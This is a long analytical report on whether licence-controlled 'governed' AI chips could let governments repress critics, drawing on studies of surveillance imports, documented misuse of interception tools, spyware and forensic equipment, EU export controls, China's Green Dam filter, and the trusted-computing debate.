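The same countries' elections tended to get worse. Beraja and colleagues combine 27 questions about elections, such as whether the government harassed the opposition and whether there was violence, into one index. Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, the index fell by 0.556 more between 2005–07 and the end of the 2010s in those that imported one standard deviation more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest. That is a large drop, since the index's standard deviation among such countries is about 0.6. Beraja and colleagues suggest that both the imports and the decline may result from a government's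 decision to tighten its political control, and they don't claim that the imports caused the decline.

Some of the details also argue against blaming the technology:

- Imports from the United States go with a decline of 0.671, which is larger, though less certain.
- The decline is much smaller for "smart city" systems, where the government is explicitly the buyer, and is not statistically significant (−0.206, with a standard error of 0.240).
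- The part of the index that covers fair elections, including whether the opposition could run, shows no clear change. The fall comes mostly from violence around elections and from problems with election monitors.

Beraja and colleagues also report that only one of the 21 countries with above-median imports during unrest became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 with below-median imports. With so few cases, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 19% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test.

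If unrest does drive demand for surveillance AI, that demand would be harder to observe with governed chips. A government that wants facial recognition after a protest currently has to order it, and the order may appear in the news. If it already held a policy key, it could start refusing licences the same week without importing anything.

### What Chinese police bought, and whether it worked

Trade records don't show how a government used what it bought. Eleven African governments have spent more than $2 billion on AI surveillance, according to a March 2026 study by the Institute of Development Studies and the African Digital Rights Network, described in Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026). The South China Morning Post reports that the institute's researchers said governments frequently repurpose systems sold for public safety to monitor and repress opponents.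 But "frequently" is not a rate, and measuring the effect of such systems requires detailed local data.

China publishes enough about its government contracts to make statistical studies of police purchases possible. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues matched about 3 million contracts from 2013 to 2019 with a list of 7,837 facial recognition companies. They then compared police purchases with 9,267 reported episodes of unrest in China's prefectures, the administrative level below the province.

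When unrest in a Chinese prefecture rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the following quarter. Unrest and purchases might both result from something else, such as a local economic boom, so Beraja and colleagues also made an estimate using only the unrest they could predict from the weather. An algorithm chose the best predictors from 18 weather variables, their combinations, and whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. This method gives a larger estimate of 0.35 to 0.38. Weather alone doesn't predict local unrest well, so the method depends heavily on combining it with unrest elsewhere.

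The purchases seem to have helped curb protest. Certain weather makes protest more likely, but it had less effect in prefectures where the police had already bought a lot of facial recognition. One standard deviation more facial recognition reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter. The statistical evidence for this reduction is moderate, reaching the 5% significance threshold in two of the four versions of the analysis. Where police had also bought many high-resolution cameras, the reduction was more than half. Cameras without facial recognition made no difference.

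Police may buy more technology in well-run prefectures, where people have less to protest about. To check this, Beraja and colleagues looked at AI that other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had bought from the same kinds of company, and found no clear effect on protest. This suggests that AI in a locality does little for political control unless the security services run it. A university's governed accelerators would likewise be of little use to a ministry that had neither a policy key nor the university's cooperation.

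Xu (2020) studied Chinese counties as they introduced digital surveillance at different times, and found that it increased arrests of political activists and spending on public security, while spending on public goods fell. Xu's explanation is that rulers can use surveillance to identify their real opponents, arrest them, and spend less on keeping everyone else content. Chip controls could at most help a government punish opponents it had already identified, and neither study measured that.

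The evidence also does not establish that AI keeps the Chinese government in power. Beraja and colleagues say they are not claiming that the country's stability rests mainly on it. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, a commentary from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), argues that AI creates pressures and disruptions for autocracies as well as opportunities.

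### Repression after Huawei equipment arrives

Telecommunications equipment resembles governed chips more closely than facial recognition does. Countries buy it to connect people, but it often comes with functions that let whoever runs the network monitor or block traffic. *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (Carter and Carter, 2025) examines what happened after governments received such equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, using records of 153 projects worth about $1.6 billion in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017.

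They find no sign that Huawei's projects went mainly to autocracies, once they control for population, income, Chinese aid and other factors. Large, poor countries that already received Chinese aid were the most likely recipients. In the raw totals, democracies received about 55% of the money, but if Indonesia, the largest recipient, is excluded, nearly 70% went to autocracies.

Carter and Carter estimate the effect on repression by comparing each recipient with a prediction of what would have happened there without the equipment. They first work out how digital repression changed over time in countries that received none. They then measure how closely each recipient followed those trends before its first large project, using at least five years of data. From this they project the recipient's level of repression in later years and subtract the projection from the observed level. The measures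 of repression are ratings by country experts from V-Dem, a research project on democracy.

The table gives the average effect of receiving at least $1 million of equipment in a year, with standard errors in brackets. Higher numbers mean more repression.

| Type of digital repression | Autocracies | Democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering of political content online | 0.399 (0.093) | 0.077 (0.052) |
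| Internet shutdowns | 0.433 (0.102) | −0.125 (0.135) |
| Monitoring of social media | 0.395 (0.165) | 0.203 (0.135) |
| Arrests for political content | 0.207 (0.077) | −0.180 (0.176) |

All four kinds of repression increased in autocracies. Carter and Carter calculate that filtering, shutdowns and monitoring rose by 20 to 25% of the average gap between autocracies and democracies, and arrests by about 10%. The effects take a year or two to appear and then last. They find no clear or consistent effect in democracies. For social media monitoring, though, the estimated effect in democracies is about half that in autocracies, and both estimates are so imprecise that the difference could be due to chance.

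Experts who see Huawei at work in a country might assume that repression has increased. Carter and Carter test for this bias by looking at Chinese aid and weapons, which should also produce it, and find no effect. They get similar results with ratings from Freedom House, an American organisation that tracks political rights. Huawei's contracts are often confidential, so the comparison group probably includes some countries that received equipment. Carter and Carter argue that this makes their estimates too low, which is true as long as the secret projects had effects similar to the known ones.

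A harder problem is that a government may order the equipment because it has already decided to crack down. That decision wouldn't show up in past trends, so the method could attribute to Huawei repression that would have happened anyway. Carter and Carter also don't compare Huawei with other suppliers. They show that the general spread of internet and telephone connections didn't increase repression, but a European company's network equipment might have had the same effect as Huawei's.

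Even so, these results undermine the argument that governed chips would be safe because people would buy them for computing. Huawei's equipment also had ordinary uses and went to all sorts of governments, yet digital repression rose in the autocracies that received it. What the recipient's institutions allowed seems to have mattered more than why anyone bought the equipment. Hicks reports that almost all the earlier literature points to quality of governance as the deciding factor, and Feldstein (2022), in *The Global Struggle Over AI Surveillance*, expects domestic politics, the global market and international norms to shape the outcome. Carter and Carter find that the rule of law, free media and an active civil society offer some protection within democracies.

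Carter and Carter also cite research that comes close to giving a rate of misuse. It found that 72 countries had Huawei devices that can inspect and block internet traffic, and it found evidence that at least 18 of those countries, or a quarter, had used them for censorship. The true share could be higher, because censorship is easy to miss. Applying the same figure to governed chips would be risky, because a network operator can use filtering equipment from the day it arrives, while an importing government could refuse someone a chip licence only if the exporter had also given it a say in the licensing.

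## Documented cases of imported equipment turned on opponents

Governments have often used imported surveillance equipment against journalists and opposition politicians. Most of that equipment is made to watch people, so a government that buys spyware to catch criminals and then spies on a critic has changed only the target. The closest parallels to governed chips are products with an ordinary purpose, such as telephone networks, whose controls a government turned against opponents.

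Good records of imported equipment being redirected against opponents are rare. Of the five cases below, Iran's comes closest, but even there the government's phone company had bought a dedicated monitoring system.

### Iran: interception in a telephone network

Nokia Siemens Networks, a joint venture of Finland's Nokia and Germany's Siemens, made telephone network equipment. In the second half of 2008, it sold Iran Telecom the Monitoring Centre, a product that could monitor, control and read communications. The company confirmed to the BBC that it had made the sale, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Hi-tech helps Iranian monitoring*.

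Nokia Siemens described its surveillance technology in Iran as standard police equipment, similar to that used "in all EU member states and the US" (Fildes, 2010, *MEPs condemn Nokia Siemens 'surveillance tech' in Iran*). Phone companies in most countries must be able to copy a suspect's calls to the police when the police have a warrant, a practice known as lawful interception. In Iran, the phone company had the equipment, and the authorities could decide whose calls to intercept.

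Press reports revealed the sale in June 2009. In February 2010, the European Parliament passed a resolution calling the hardware instrumental in the "persecution and arrests of Iranian dissidents". Nokia Siemens Networks acknowledged in its *Statement to the European Parliament Public Hearing on New Information Technologies* that there were credible reports of Iran using telecommunications monitoring to suppress dissent. The company said it had halted all work on monitoring centres there in 2009 and should have understood the situation sooner. This is a significant admission from a supplier, but it concerns monitoring in Iran generally and doesn't link the Monitoring Centre to any particular arrest.

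The company left the monitoring-centre business but kept selling what it called "passive" interception, according to EUobserver's *EU company admits blame for sale of phone-snooping gadgets to Iran*. A passive system does nothing until someone specifies whom to intercept and where to send the data, usually with a police warrant. The company's representative said that international standards require phone networks to have this capability.

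Passive interception is the closest parallel to a governed chip. The function is included for a lawful purpose in a product that people buy for other reasons, and it works equally well for a kidnapping investigation and a political one. Requiring a warrant protects dissidents only if the judge who signs it is independent.

### Uganda and Zambia: help from a supplier's technicians

NDTV reported that Huawei had employees in both countries to provide telecommunications services and a "safe city" programme, a network of cameras and sensors nominally meant to improve public safety. In August 2019, the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei technicians had also helped the two governments spy on their opponents.

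The target in Uganda was Robert Kyagulanyi, a popular musician and opposition politician known as Bobi Wine. According to DW's *Huawei, Africa and the global reach of surveillance tech* (2019), the Journal reported that Huawei engineers had helped the authorities hack his WhatsApp and Skype accounts. In Zambia, technicians allegedly helped the government access the communications of bloggers who ran a pro-opposition news site, and police then tracked and arrested them.

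One of the Journal's sources was a public Facebook post from that April, in which Zambia's ruling party said police working with "Chinese experts at Huawei" had tracked down four bloggers, according to The China Project's *Huawei helps African governments spy on opponents* (2019). Huawei and both governments denied the allegations. The investigation didn't find that the Chinese government had taken part or that Huawei itself knew what its employees were doing, according to SiliconANGLE's *Huawei employees allegedly helped African governments spy on opponents* (2019).

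The Facebook post is hard to reconcile with a flat denial, although a ruling party might exaggerate its technical abilities to frighten other bloggers. The evidence for Uganda is weaker because it depends on the newspaper's sources.

These cases are weak examples of a civilian network turned against the opposition, though people sometimes cite them as such. SecurityWeek reported that the tool in Uganda was spyware. If the allegations are true, the governments redirected the expertise of engineers who were in the country for other work. Governed chips would be less open to this kind of informal help, because a friendly technician could unplug a server but couldn't issue or change a licence without access to the policy key.

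### Pakistan: an interception system and a national firewall

Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025), based on a year-long investigation with several news organisations and technical groups, describes two systems in Pakistan. The first, the Lawful Intercept Management System, is officially for lawful interception and uses technology from the German company Utimaco and the Emirati company Datafusion. Pakistan's telecommunications regulator requires phone and internet companies to install it, and the armed forces and the main intelligence service, the ISI, use it.

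An operator who enters a phone number can intercept that phone's calls and texts and see its location. The operator can also read any unencrypted web page the user visits, but for encrypted sites learns only which site it was. Amnesty International estimates that the government can use this system to spy on more than four million people at a time. One journalist said that after he published a story on corruption, officials questioned people he had phoned or messaged. The system could have revealed those contacts, but officials could also have learned about them in other ways.

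The second system is a firewall that can block websites, internet access and virtual private networks (VPNs), which people use to get round censorship. According to Amnesty International's *Shadows of control*, the regulator first invited bids for the firewall in 2018. It wanted software that would search the internet for keywords and block content it considered "immoral". The Canadian company Sandvine supplied the first version. After Sandvine pulled out in 2023, the Chinese company Geedge Networks supplied a replacement, with components from Niagara Networks in the United States and Thales in France.

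Investigators found the suppliers by searching commercial databases of shipping records, where Sandvine appears as early as 2017. A leak of Geedge's internal files revealed the replacement. Of the 20 companies that Amnesty International contacted, only Niagara and Sandvine (by then called AppLogic Networks) replied to its questions. Datafusion and Utimaco had answered an earlier set. The Pakistani government did not reply. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025), Thales said it had "nothing to do with the surveillance function" of Geedge's product.

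The firewall is a poor parallel to a governed chip because the regulator wanted censorship from the start. The interception system is a better parallel in one respect, because private firms have to impose the state's control on their customers. A mobile phone company can't get a radio spectrum licence unless it installs the system. A government could similarly permit data centres to operate only if they used chips that accepted its licences.

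### Morocco: spyware sold against crime

The Israeli company NSO Group sells governments Pegasus, spyware that takes over phones remotely, for use against crime and terrorism. In October 2026, Amnesty International reported that Moroccan authorities had used spyware, phone interception, tracking devices and hidden recorders against journalists, human rights defenders and other critics. Amnesty linked Pegasus to Morocco's domestic intelligence agency, the Direction Générale de la Surveillance du Territoire. A former security agent described how the surveillance worked. Morocco had previously denied using spyware on its citizens, according to allAfrica's *Morocco Accused of Using Spyware Against Activists, Journalists* (2026).

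Morocco is one of several governments accused of this. Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) says Rwanda has used Pegasus against journalists and dissidents since at least 2017. It also cites researchers who found substantial evidence that Azerbaijan was a customer, and that someone had used Pegasus on journalists, activists and a UN worker in Armenia. NSO did not respond to Human Rights Watch's request for comment.

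The Pegasus cases are relevant to the promises that come with a sale. A chip exporter might give an importing government a say in licensing on the understanding that it would refuse licences only to smugglers. Governments that bought Pegasus to fight crime evidently did not feel bound by that purpose. The cases don't show that governments look for hidden uses in civilian products, because Pegasus has no ordinary civilian purpose.

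### Russia: a forensic tool after the supplier had left

Cellebrite, another Israeli company, sells equipment that extracts data from phones, including locked ones, and markets it to police as a lawful way to collect evidence. *Russia Breaks Into Human Rights Activist’s Phone With Cellebrite*, by the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, gives an unusually complete account of one case. The Citizen Lab found that Russian authorities had used the equipment on the iPhone of Andrey Pivovarov, a political activist and former director of the organisation Open Russia.

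Security services took Pivovarov off a plane in St Petersburg on 31 May 2021 and confiscated his devices. Traces on his iPhone show that someone connected it to Cellebrite equipment on 17 June. In their report, the Interior Ministry's forensic experts name the Cellebrite products and describe how they searched his data for political topics and for prominent opposition figures, such as Open Russia's founder, Mikhail Khodorkovsky. The experts couldn't get into his MacBook because it was encrypted. In July 2022, Pivovarov received a four-year sentence for running an "undesirable" organisation.

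The authorities returned his devices to his lawyer in 2023, and he left prison in a prisoner exchange in August 2024. He met the researchers at a conference in Berlin a year later. This is the best-proven of the five cases because both forensic traces and an official document support it.

Cellebrite had publicly cancelled its Russian contracts in March 2021, three months before the search. It replied in an email sent on its behalf (Gee, 2026, *Response Requested*) that any later use in Russia was "entirely unauthorized" and that equipment from before the cancellation would be incompatible with modern phones. Equipment that is obsolete in 2026 could still have worked in June 2021. In the same email, the company complained that it had not seen the findings before publication, and said that it supplies its technology only under licence and for legally authorised uses.

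### Whether the suppliers could have stopped it

Cellebrite tried to cut Russia off but largely failed, because the equipment had an offline mode and most of its functions kept working after the cancellation ended updates. Cellebrite's licence agreement says the company can disable its products remotely, but earlier reporting suggested that this ability was missing or ineffective. Cellebrite now says it is moving all customers to subscriptions, and that a device will "immediately stop working" when its licence expires.

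Short licences would probably have protected Pivovarov. If Cellebrite had issued 30-day licences and stopped renewing them at the end of March 2021, every unit in Russia would have stopped working by the end of April, about seven weeks before the police searched his phone, provided they couldn't bypass the expiry check. Annual licences would have been much less useful. With expiry dates spread evenly over the year, only about 21% of the units would have stopped by 17 June, and the police could have taken the phone to one that still worked.

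Operating licences on governed chips use the same mechanism, which can protect or harm a government's critics depending on who controls the renewals. An exporter that signed each chip licence itself would have the continuing control that Cellebrite lacked in 2021.

A supplier with that control may still not use it to protect anyone. According to the Citizen Lab, Cellebrite ended contracts in Serbia, Bangladesh and several other places after reports of abuse. It apparently did not do so in Kenya or Jordan, where the researchers had forensic proof that authorities had used its tools on activists. Resellers reportedly kept supplying Hong Kong with equipment and updates after Cellebrite had officially left. An expiring licence would not have prevented that if the resellers could also renew it.

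Geedge had more control than any other supplier in these cases. Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) reports that researchers found its systems rely on company employees in China to manage them remotely. Geedge also shared data about its clients' internet users with students at a research laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Besides Pakistan, its clients included the governments of Myanmar, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan. Because a company that sells censorship has no reason to stop a client from censoring, Geedge's continuing control did not protect the public, and it gave the company access to foreigners' data.

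When other suppliers left, someone else took over the work. Pakistan replaced Sandvine with Geedge the same year Sandvine pulled out. Nokia Siemens Networks sold its monitoring business to a German investment firm in March 2009, three months before the press reports about Iran, so the sale can't have been a response to them. The business continued under other names. Amnesty International traces Datafusion, a supplier of Pakistan's interception system, back to that business through a company called Trovicor.

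Because so few companies can make frontier AI chips, an exporter that refused to help with political licensing would be harder to replace than Sandvine and could have more influence. It would have less influence if the importer was content with slower chips from a supplier that asked less about how they would be used.

### What export rules prevented

The European Union has the most ambitious export rules on surveillance technology. Its Dual-Use Regulation covers goods with both civilian and military uses, and the EU strengthened it in 2021, partly to prevent sales to repressive governments. Exporters need a licence for six listed types of surveillance technology, including interception systems, spyware and forensic tools. A "catch-all" clause extends the licence requirement to unlisted surveillance products that are or may be intended for internal repression or serious human rights violations.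 National authorities decide on each licence and are supposed to consider the risk of repression.

Human Rights Watch found serious weaknesses in this system. Authorities have to take human rights into account, but the rules don't clearly require them to refuse a licence whenever abuse is likely. Related EU rules require them to refuse if there is a "clear risk" of internal repression, but leave them to judge what is clear. The catch-all clause depends largely on exporters reporting risks in their own sales, which is against their interests. Official guidelines list warning signs but don't require exporters to check for them.

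EU member states approved 293 licences for surveillance technology in 2024 and refused 13, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). The refusal rate was about 4%, down from about 6% in 2023, when they approved 330 and refused 20. The low rate doesn't prove that officials are careless, since many of the buyers may be harmless and exporters may not apply when they expect a refusal. The figures don't show how many bad applications the rules deter, if any.

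The successful applications to export to repressive governments are more informative. Human Rights Watch obtained records from seven member states under freedom of information laws. They show that Bulgaria licensed exports of spyware, interception systems or both to Azerbaijan in 2022, and that Poland licensed exports of interception systems to Rwanda in 2023. Azerbaijan and Rwanda already had documented histories of digital surveillance of critics. Poland said it had checked for a risk of human rights violations and found none. Bulgaria said it had a zero-tolerance policy on abuses, but wouldn't discuss the details because of commercial secrecy.

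Further records identified one of the Bulgarian exporters as Circles, a company affiliated with NSO. Human Rights Watch's *Bulgaria Licensed Surveillance Exports to Rights Violators* (2026) covers licences from 2018 to 2023, including those granted to Circles. The company sold to police and intelligence agencies in Azerbaijan, Morocco, the United Arab Emirates, El Salvador and several other countries, according to The Record's *Bulgaria allowed surveillance tech firm to sell products to repressive regimes*. Its products can track phones in real time and intercept calls. Circles says they are only for fighting terrorism and crime, and did not answer Human Rights Watch's four requests for comment.

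These records show that governments with poor records could buy the equipment legally, both before and after the EU tightened its rules, but not that any buyer used a particular Bulgarian or Polish system on an opponent. Outsiders would find that hard to establish, because the Commission's guidelines have member states report equipment types separately from destinations. The Commission says it wants to protect exporters' identities, since only a few companies sell such items. France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain, which are among the largest exporters, either refused Human Rights Watch's requests or ignored them.

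Some exports may be missing from the figures. Mulassano (2026) reports in *Dual-use goods* that of the 320 applications in 2024, 233 were for interception systems and 18 for intrusion software, but none were for forensic or investigative tools, the category that includes Cellebrite's products. It seems unlikely that no European company wanted to sell such tools, and Sweden's licensing authority has confirmed that it reports only limited data.

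Promises about end use are weakest where the government controls the courts. Cellebrite's condition that customers use its products for legally authorised purposes would not necessarily have ruled out the search of Pivovarov's phone, because the search was part of an official criminal case. A chip exporter would have the same problem if it required its partner to refuse licences only "in accordance with the law".

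The main American instrument is the Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to provide certain American technology to the foreign companies and organisations on it. The US Commerce Department added NSO Group, which makes the Pegasus spyware, in November 2021. According to Human Rights Watch, the Citizen Lab found that Azerbaijan had probably used Pegasus on members of Armenian civil society during the two countries' conflict in 2023, so the listing did not end the spyware's use. A listing restricts what a company can buy but doesn't disable what its customers already have.

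The department also listed Sandvine in February 2024 and removed it that October, after the company committed to leaving non-democratic countries. This is better evidence that a listing can change a supplier's behaviour. The listing made no difference to Pakistan's firewall, which by then ran on Geedge's technology.

Criminal courts have slowly begun to hold some sellers responsible. In February 2026, a Greek court convicted four executives linked to Intellexa, the seller of the Predator spyware, including Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, who had also co-founded Circles. The Greek journalist Thanasis Koukakis, one of the people spied on, waited almost five years for the ruling (Rijtano, 2026, *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware*). Because Greece is a democracy, the case suggests that the temptation to misuse spyware isn't confined to authoritarian states, and that independent courts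 remedy abuse more reliably than they prevent it.

Rules on surveillance technology would probably not apply to governed chips. The EU regulation defines the relevant items as ones "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance" of people. A chip that stops when its licence runs out does not monitor anyone, and a signed record is not covert if the owner knows about it. The catch-all clause extends the list of surveillance products, but only to products that meet the definition. To prevent political licensing, an exporting country would need to put conditions on the sharing of policy keys or signing rights, which existing surveillance controls were not written to cover.

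### Why the cases don't give a rate of misuse

The number of published cases depends both on how many buyers misuse the equipment and on how often outsiders find out.

Suppose 100 governments buy a product and researchers document misuse by ten of them. The misuse rate could be 10%, if researchers caught every case, but it could equally be 50%, if they caught one in five. Both rates would produce the same number of known cases, so we can't work out the true rate from that number alone.

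The Citizen Lab lists Cellebrite customers in two tables. One has ten places with reported abuse, four of them with forensic confirmation, and the other has 14 countries where the sale itself was a cause for concern. The researchers selected all 24 because of reported abuse or worrying sales and left out the many police forces that raised no such concerns, so the share with reported abuse (ten of 24, or 42%) is not the rate of misuse among all customers. Some of the 14 may well have misused the product without anyone finding out.

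Discovery also depends on luck and on the victim's contacts. The search of Pivovarov's phone became known only after about five years, and might never have been discovered if the authorities had kept the phone or if he had still been in prison. The Citizen Lab found that Pegasus had infected the phone of Kouloglou, a member of the European Parliament, while he was serving on the committee investigating Pegasus. If spyware can go unnoticed there, it can surely do so in a country without independent researchers. The published cases therefore probably underrepresent the most closed states.

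A better method starts with a list of countries that have the equipment and checks each one for misuse. The research on Huawei filtering devices that Carter and Carter cite comes closest to this. The EU's licensing data could support a similar study of interception systems if the Commission published which equipment went to which country.

Misuse of governed chips would be easier to notice than spyware in one way, because a university knows when its cluster has stopped. But if a company dropped a project for fear of losing its licences, there would be no licence refusal to investigate.

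## Government orders to put controls inside computers and phones

Pakistan could make phone companies install interception equipment because they needed its permission to operate. Orders to put controls inside the computers and phones that people buy have a more mixed record. China abandoned the most ambitious order within three months and India withdrew another within days, but Russia has kept one in force. China's security standards for organisations' computer systems also include hardware checks on software.

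### Green Dam

In an order dated 19 May 2009, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology required all personal computers sold in mainland China after 1 July to come with a web filter called Green Dam–Youth Escort. The ministry didn't post the order on its website until 9 June. The order applied to Chinese and foreign manufacturers, in a market of nearly 40 million computers a year, according to *Chinese Government Requires Censorship Software To Accompany Computers Sold After July 1* (2009), by the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, a US government body. Manufacturers had to report how many computers they shipped with the filter, though the order listed no penalties.

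The government said it wanted to protect young people from "harmful information", chiefly pornography. It bought a one-year licence for the whole country, reportedly for 40 million yuan, from two little-known companies, Jinhui and Dazheng. Li, Chan and colleagues attribute the image filter to Jinhui and say Dazheng probably wrote the text filter.

Green Dam's political censorship was in its text filter. Wolchok, Yao and Halderman at the University of Michigan decrypted the filter's word lists and found obscenities alongside politically sensitive phrases, such as references to Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans (*Analysis of the Green Dam Censorware System*, 2009).

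The filter also reacted to text outside web pages. In tests for OpenNet Initiative's *China's Green Dam*, Green Dam closed Notepad, a simple text editor, within seconds of someone typing the address of a Falun Gong website. After a user visited the website of the Epoch Times, a newspaper critical of the Chinese government, the browser could shut down whenever the user typed the letter "e", because the browser then suggested the banned address.

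An update that June removed most of the categories for pornography, games and drugs. The OpenNet researchers then found that searches for "sex" led to no blocked pages, while the political filter worked much as before. They thought this was probably a mistake. The Michigan analysis suggests it happened because the update disabled blacklists that Green Dam's makers appeared to have copied from CyberSitter, an American filter. A separate list of more than 6,000 lines stayed active, so some filtering of pornography may have survived. The episode is therefore poor evidence of a plan to drop child protection, but it shows that a supplier can change what a control is for with one update, even by accident.

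Owners could turn off the software's filters, or uninstall it if they knew its password, but the OpenNet researchers expected many people to keep the default settings.

The software also exposed its users to attack. Within 12 hours of testing, Wolchok and colleagues found that any website a user visited could take control of the computer. Jinhui fixed that flaw in mid-June, but the researchers found another in just over an hour. Blacklist updates travelled over an unencrypted connection, so someone impersonating the update server could have installed malicious code. A governed chip would check a signature before accepting an update, which would keep most criminals out. That check would also deprive opponents of a security argument they could make without mentioning politics.

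### Why China retreated

The order met opposition inside and outside China. Two Chinese law and media scholars complained to the State Council, China's cabinet, that it restricted freedom of expression and broke competition law. The state-run China Daily asked who would decide what to block. In surveys by four Chinese web portals, more than four in five respondents said they would remove the software or not use it. Nineteen trade associations from the United States, Europe, Japan and Canada asked the ministry to reconsider, and two members of the US cabinet questioned whether the order complied with World Trade Organization rules. Solid Oak, which made CyberSitter, sent legal warnings to American computer makers. Jinhui denied copying Solid Oak's code.

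On 30 June, hours before the deadline, the ministry postponed the requirement. McDonald (2009), reporting for the Associated Press, called this a rare reversal under domestic and international pressure. An openDemocracy commentary listed it among ten "internet incidents" in the first half of 2009 in which officials lost out to sceptical internet users. The ministry itself attributed the delay to companies telling it that the workload was heavy and the notice short, according to CECC's *Chinese Government Delays Pre-Installation of Censorship Software on Computers Sold in China*.

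The minister, Li Yizhong, dropped the mandate for ordinary consumers on 13 August. International Business Times' *China backs down from Internet filter plans* reports that he conceded the plan had not been thoughtful enough. The American embassy found that the industry was still wary. In US Embassy Beijing's *China Officially "Uninstalls" Green Dam Internet* (2009), a Dell manager suggests that the policy could return within six months, with better public relations.

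It is hard to say which kind of pressure mattered most. The manufacturers didn't act together. Lenovo, the largest domestic manufacturer, sold more than a quarter of China's computers and had begun installing Green Dam, as had the Taiwanese company Acer. Apple had a waiver because the software didn't run on its operating system. The government backed down even though it could count on Lenovo, which suggests that resistance from manufacturers wasn't the main obstacle.

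The order stayed in force for schools, internet cafes and other public places, where the government had much more authority and consumer choice was not an issue. Even so, by October some of these places had never installed the software or had removed it, according to OpenNet Initiative's *Green Dam Enforcement Watered Down* (2009). One Beijing school took it off most of its computers because it clashed with the school's administrative programs. A district education official told Reuters that the district was under pressure from both orders from above and complaints from schools (interview carried in InternetNews' *Another Nail in the Coffin for Green Dam?*). Green Dam failed partly because it was a bad product, so its failure is weaker evidence of how the public would receive a control that worked.

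### The dispute over trusted computing

Green Dam was ordinary software, so an owner could delete it. Several years earlier, computer scientists had argued over a hardware technology that would make such controls much harder to escape.

Trusted computing lets a computer prove which software it is running. As the computer starts, it calculates a digital fingerprint of each important piece of software and records it in a small security chip. Any change to the software changes the fingerprint. The chip can keep a decryption key locked unless the fingerprints match the expected ones, so that a virus that has altered the operating system can't read the owner's files. It can also sign the fingerprints and send them to someone else, such as a bank, as proof of what the computer is running. This second function, called remote attestation, is a simple form of the verification that governed AI chips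 would provide.

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, published the first version of his warning, *TCPA / Palladium Frequently Asked Questions*, in June 2002. He thought the industry's main aim was to stop people copying music and software. Programs on trusted machines would download blacklists of pirated files and refuse to open any file listed, and owners couldn't tamper with the programs to prevent this.

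Anderson (2003), in *`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*, expected the blacklists to spread to politics step by step. The police would get an order against an image of child abuse, then a litigant would get one against a libellous document. Eventually, a dictator's secret police could delete everything a dissident had written on such a system, including her tax return and her children's birthday cards. Whoever controlled the infrastructure would have enormous power, and courts or government agencies could take it over without the owners' knowledge.

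David Safford, a researcher at IBM, had replied to an earlier version of the warning in *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* (Safford, 2002). He gave his own views rather than IBM's and defended only the security chip, leaving Microsoft to defend its larger project, Palladium. He wrote that the chip answered requests from other parts of the computer and could neither run programs nor block them, that its specification contained no list of banned serial numbers, and that owners could switch it off. He said that both good and dishonest programs could use the chip, and compared the criticism to calls for a ban on encryption because terrorists use it.

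Much of this was correct, and Anderson's 2003 version describes the chip as a passive monitor. But the warning doesn't depend on the chip doing the blocking, because a program can do that, and attestation proves to the program's maker that nobody has altered it. Safford was largely describing a component, while Anderson was describing the system that companies might build around it.

Safford defended the security chip by stressing that it had little protection against its owner, because it was meant to protect the owner's data from outsiders. That defence would be of little use to the designers of governed AI chips, because a flexHEG device has to resist tampering by its owner and can block the accelerator's work.

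Trusted computing's developers also argued that attestation was voluntary, since a user could always decline. Schoen (2003), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, replied in *Trusted Computing* that this choice means little if a bank or website turns away everyone who declines. He proposed an "Owner Override", which would let an owner physically at the computer make the chip sign a false description of the computer's software. A virus couldn't do this, so attestation would still reveal tampering the owner didn't know about, but nobody could use it to dictate what software the owner ran.

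The override is a good solution for home computers, but it can't work for governed accelerators, because smugglers could use it too. Their designers have to accept the feature that Schoen most objected to, so they rely on safeguards over who holds the keys.

Since then, security chips have become standard in personal computers, and Windows 11 has required one since 2021. The chips mostly protect encrypted disks and logins. Microsoft abandoned most of Palladium, and no government is known to have used trusted computing to delete a dissident's documents from other people's machines.

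Anderson's broader point about whoever controls the infrastructure has held up better on phones. iPhones have ordinarily run only software that Apple has approved, and in 2017 Apple removed many virtual private network apps from its Chinese store to comply with Chinese rules. Apple had a large business in China to protect, so the Chinese government didn't need Apple's signing key to get the apps removed. A government might be able to put similar pressure on a chipmaker that held the policy key to governed accelerators.

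### Trusted verification in China's security rules

China has made trusted computing part of its Multi-Level Protection Scheme, which sorts computer systems into levels by importance and sets security requirements for each level. The scheme is compulsory for everyone who owns or operates a network in China, according to Alibaba Cloud's *MLPS 2.0 Compliance*. The third level covers government, finance, healthcare, energy and critical infrastructure. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, enforces the scheme by making operators register their systems and have licensed organisations test them periodically, according to Open Security Architecture's *GB/T 22239-2019 Multi-Level Protection Scheme 2.0 (Level 3)*.

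*Technical requirements of security design for classified protection of cybersecurity* (Standardization Administration of PRC, 2019), the scheme's design standard, took effect in December 2019. Even at the lowest level, it calls for computers to carry out "trusted verification" from startup until the operating system is running. Each step begins from a trusted root, a component that the rest of the system relies on to be genuine. For mobile systems, it also calls for a mechanism that prevents apps without an authenticated signature from being installed or run.

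The risk of domestic repression depends most on who decides which software counts as trusted. At the second level, the standard gives that job to system administrators, who work for the organisation that runs the system. They manage the trusted certificates and the reference library against which the computer checks its software. A university following this standard would therefore choose which software passed the hardware-backed checks on its own machines.

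That is very different from a ministry holding a policy key, but it would make the next step easier. The government could order operators to add a state certificate to their systems or remove a particular program from their reference libraries, then use the periodic tests to check compliance. The design standard contains no such order. The stated aims are ordinary, such as protecting data and stopping malicious code, and a bank in any country would want much the same.

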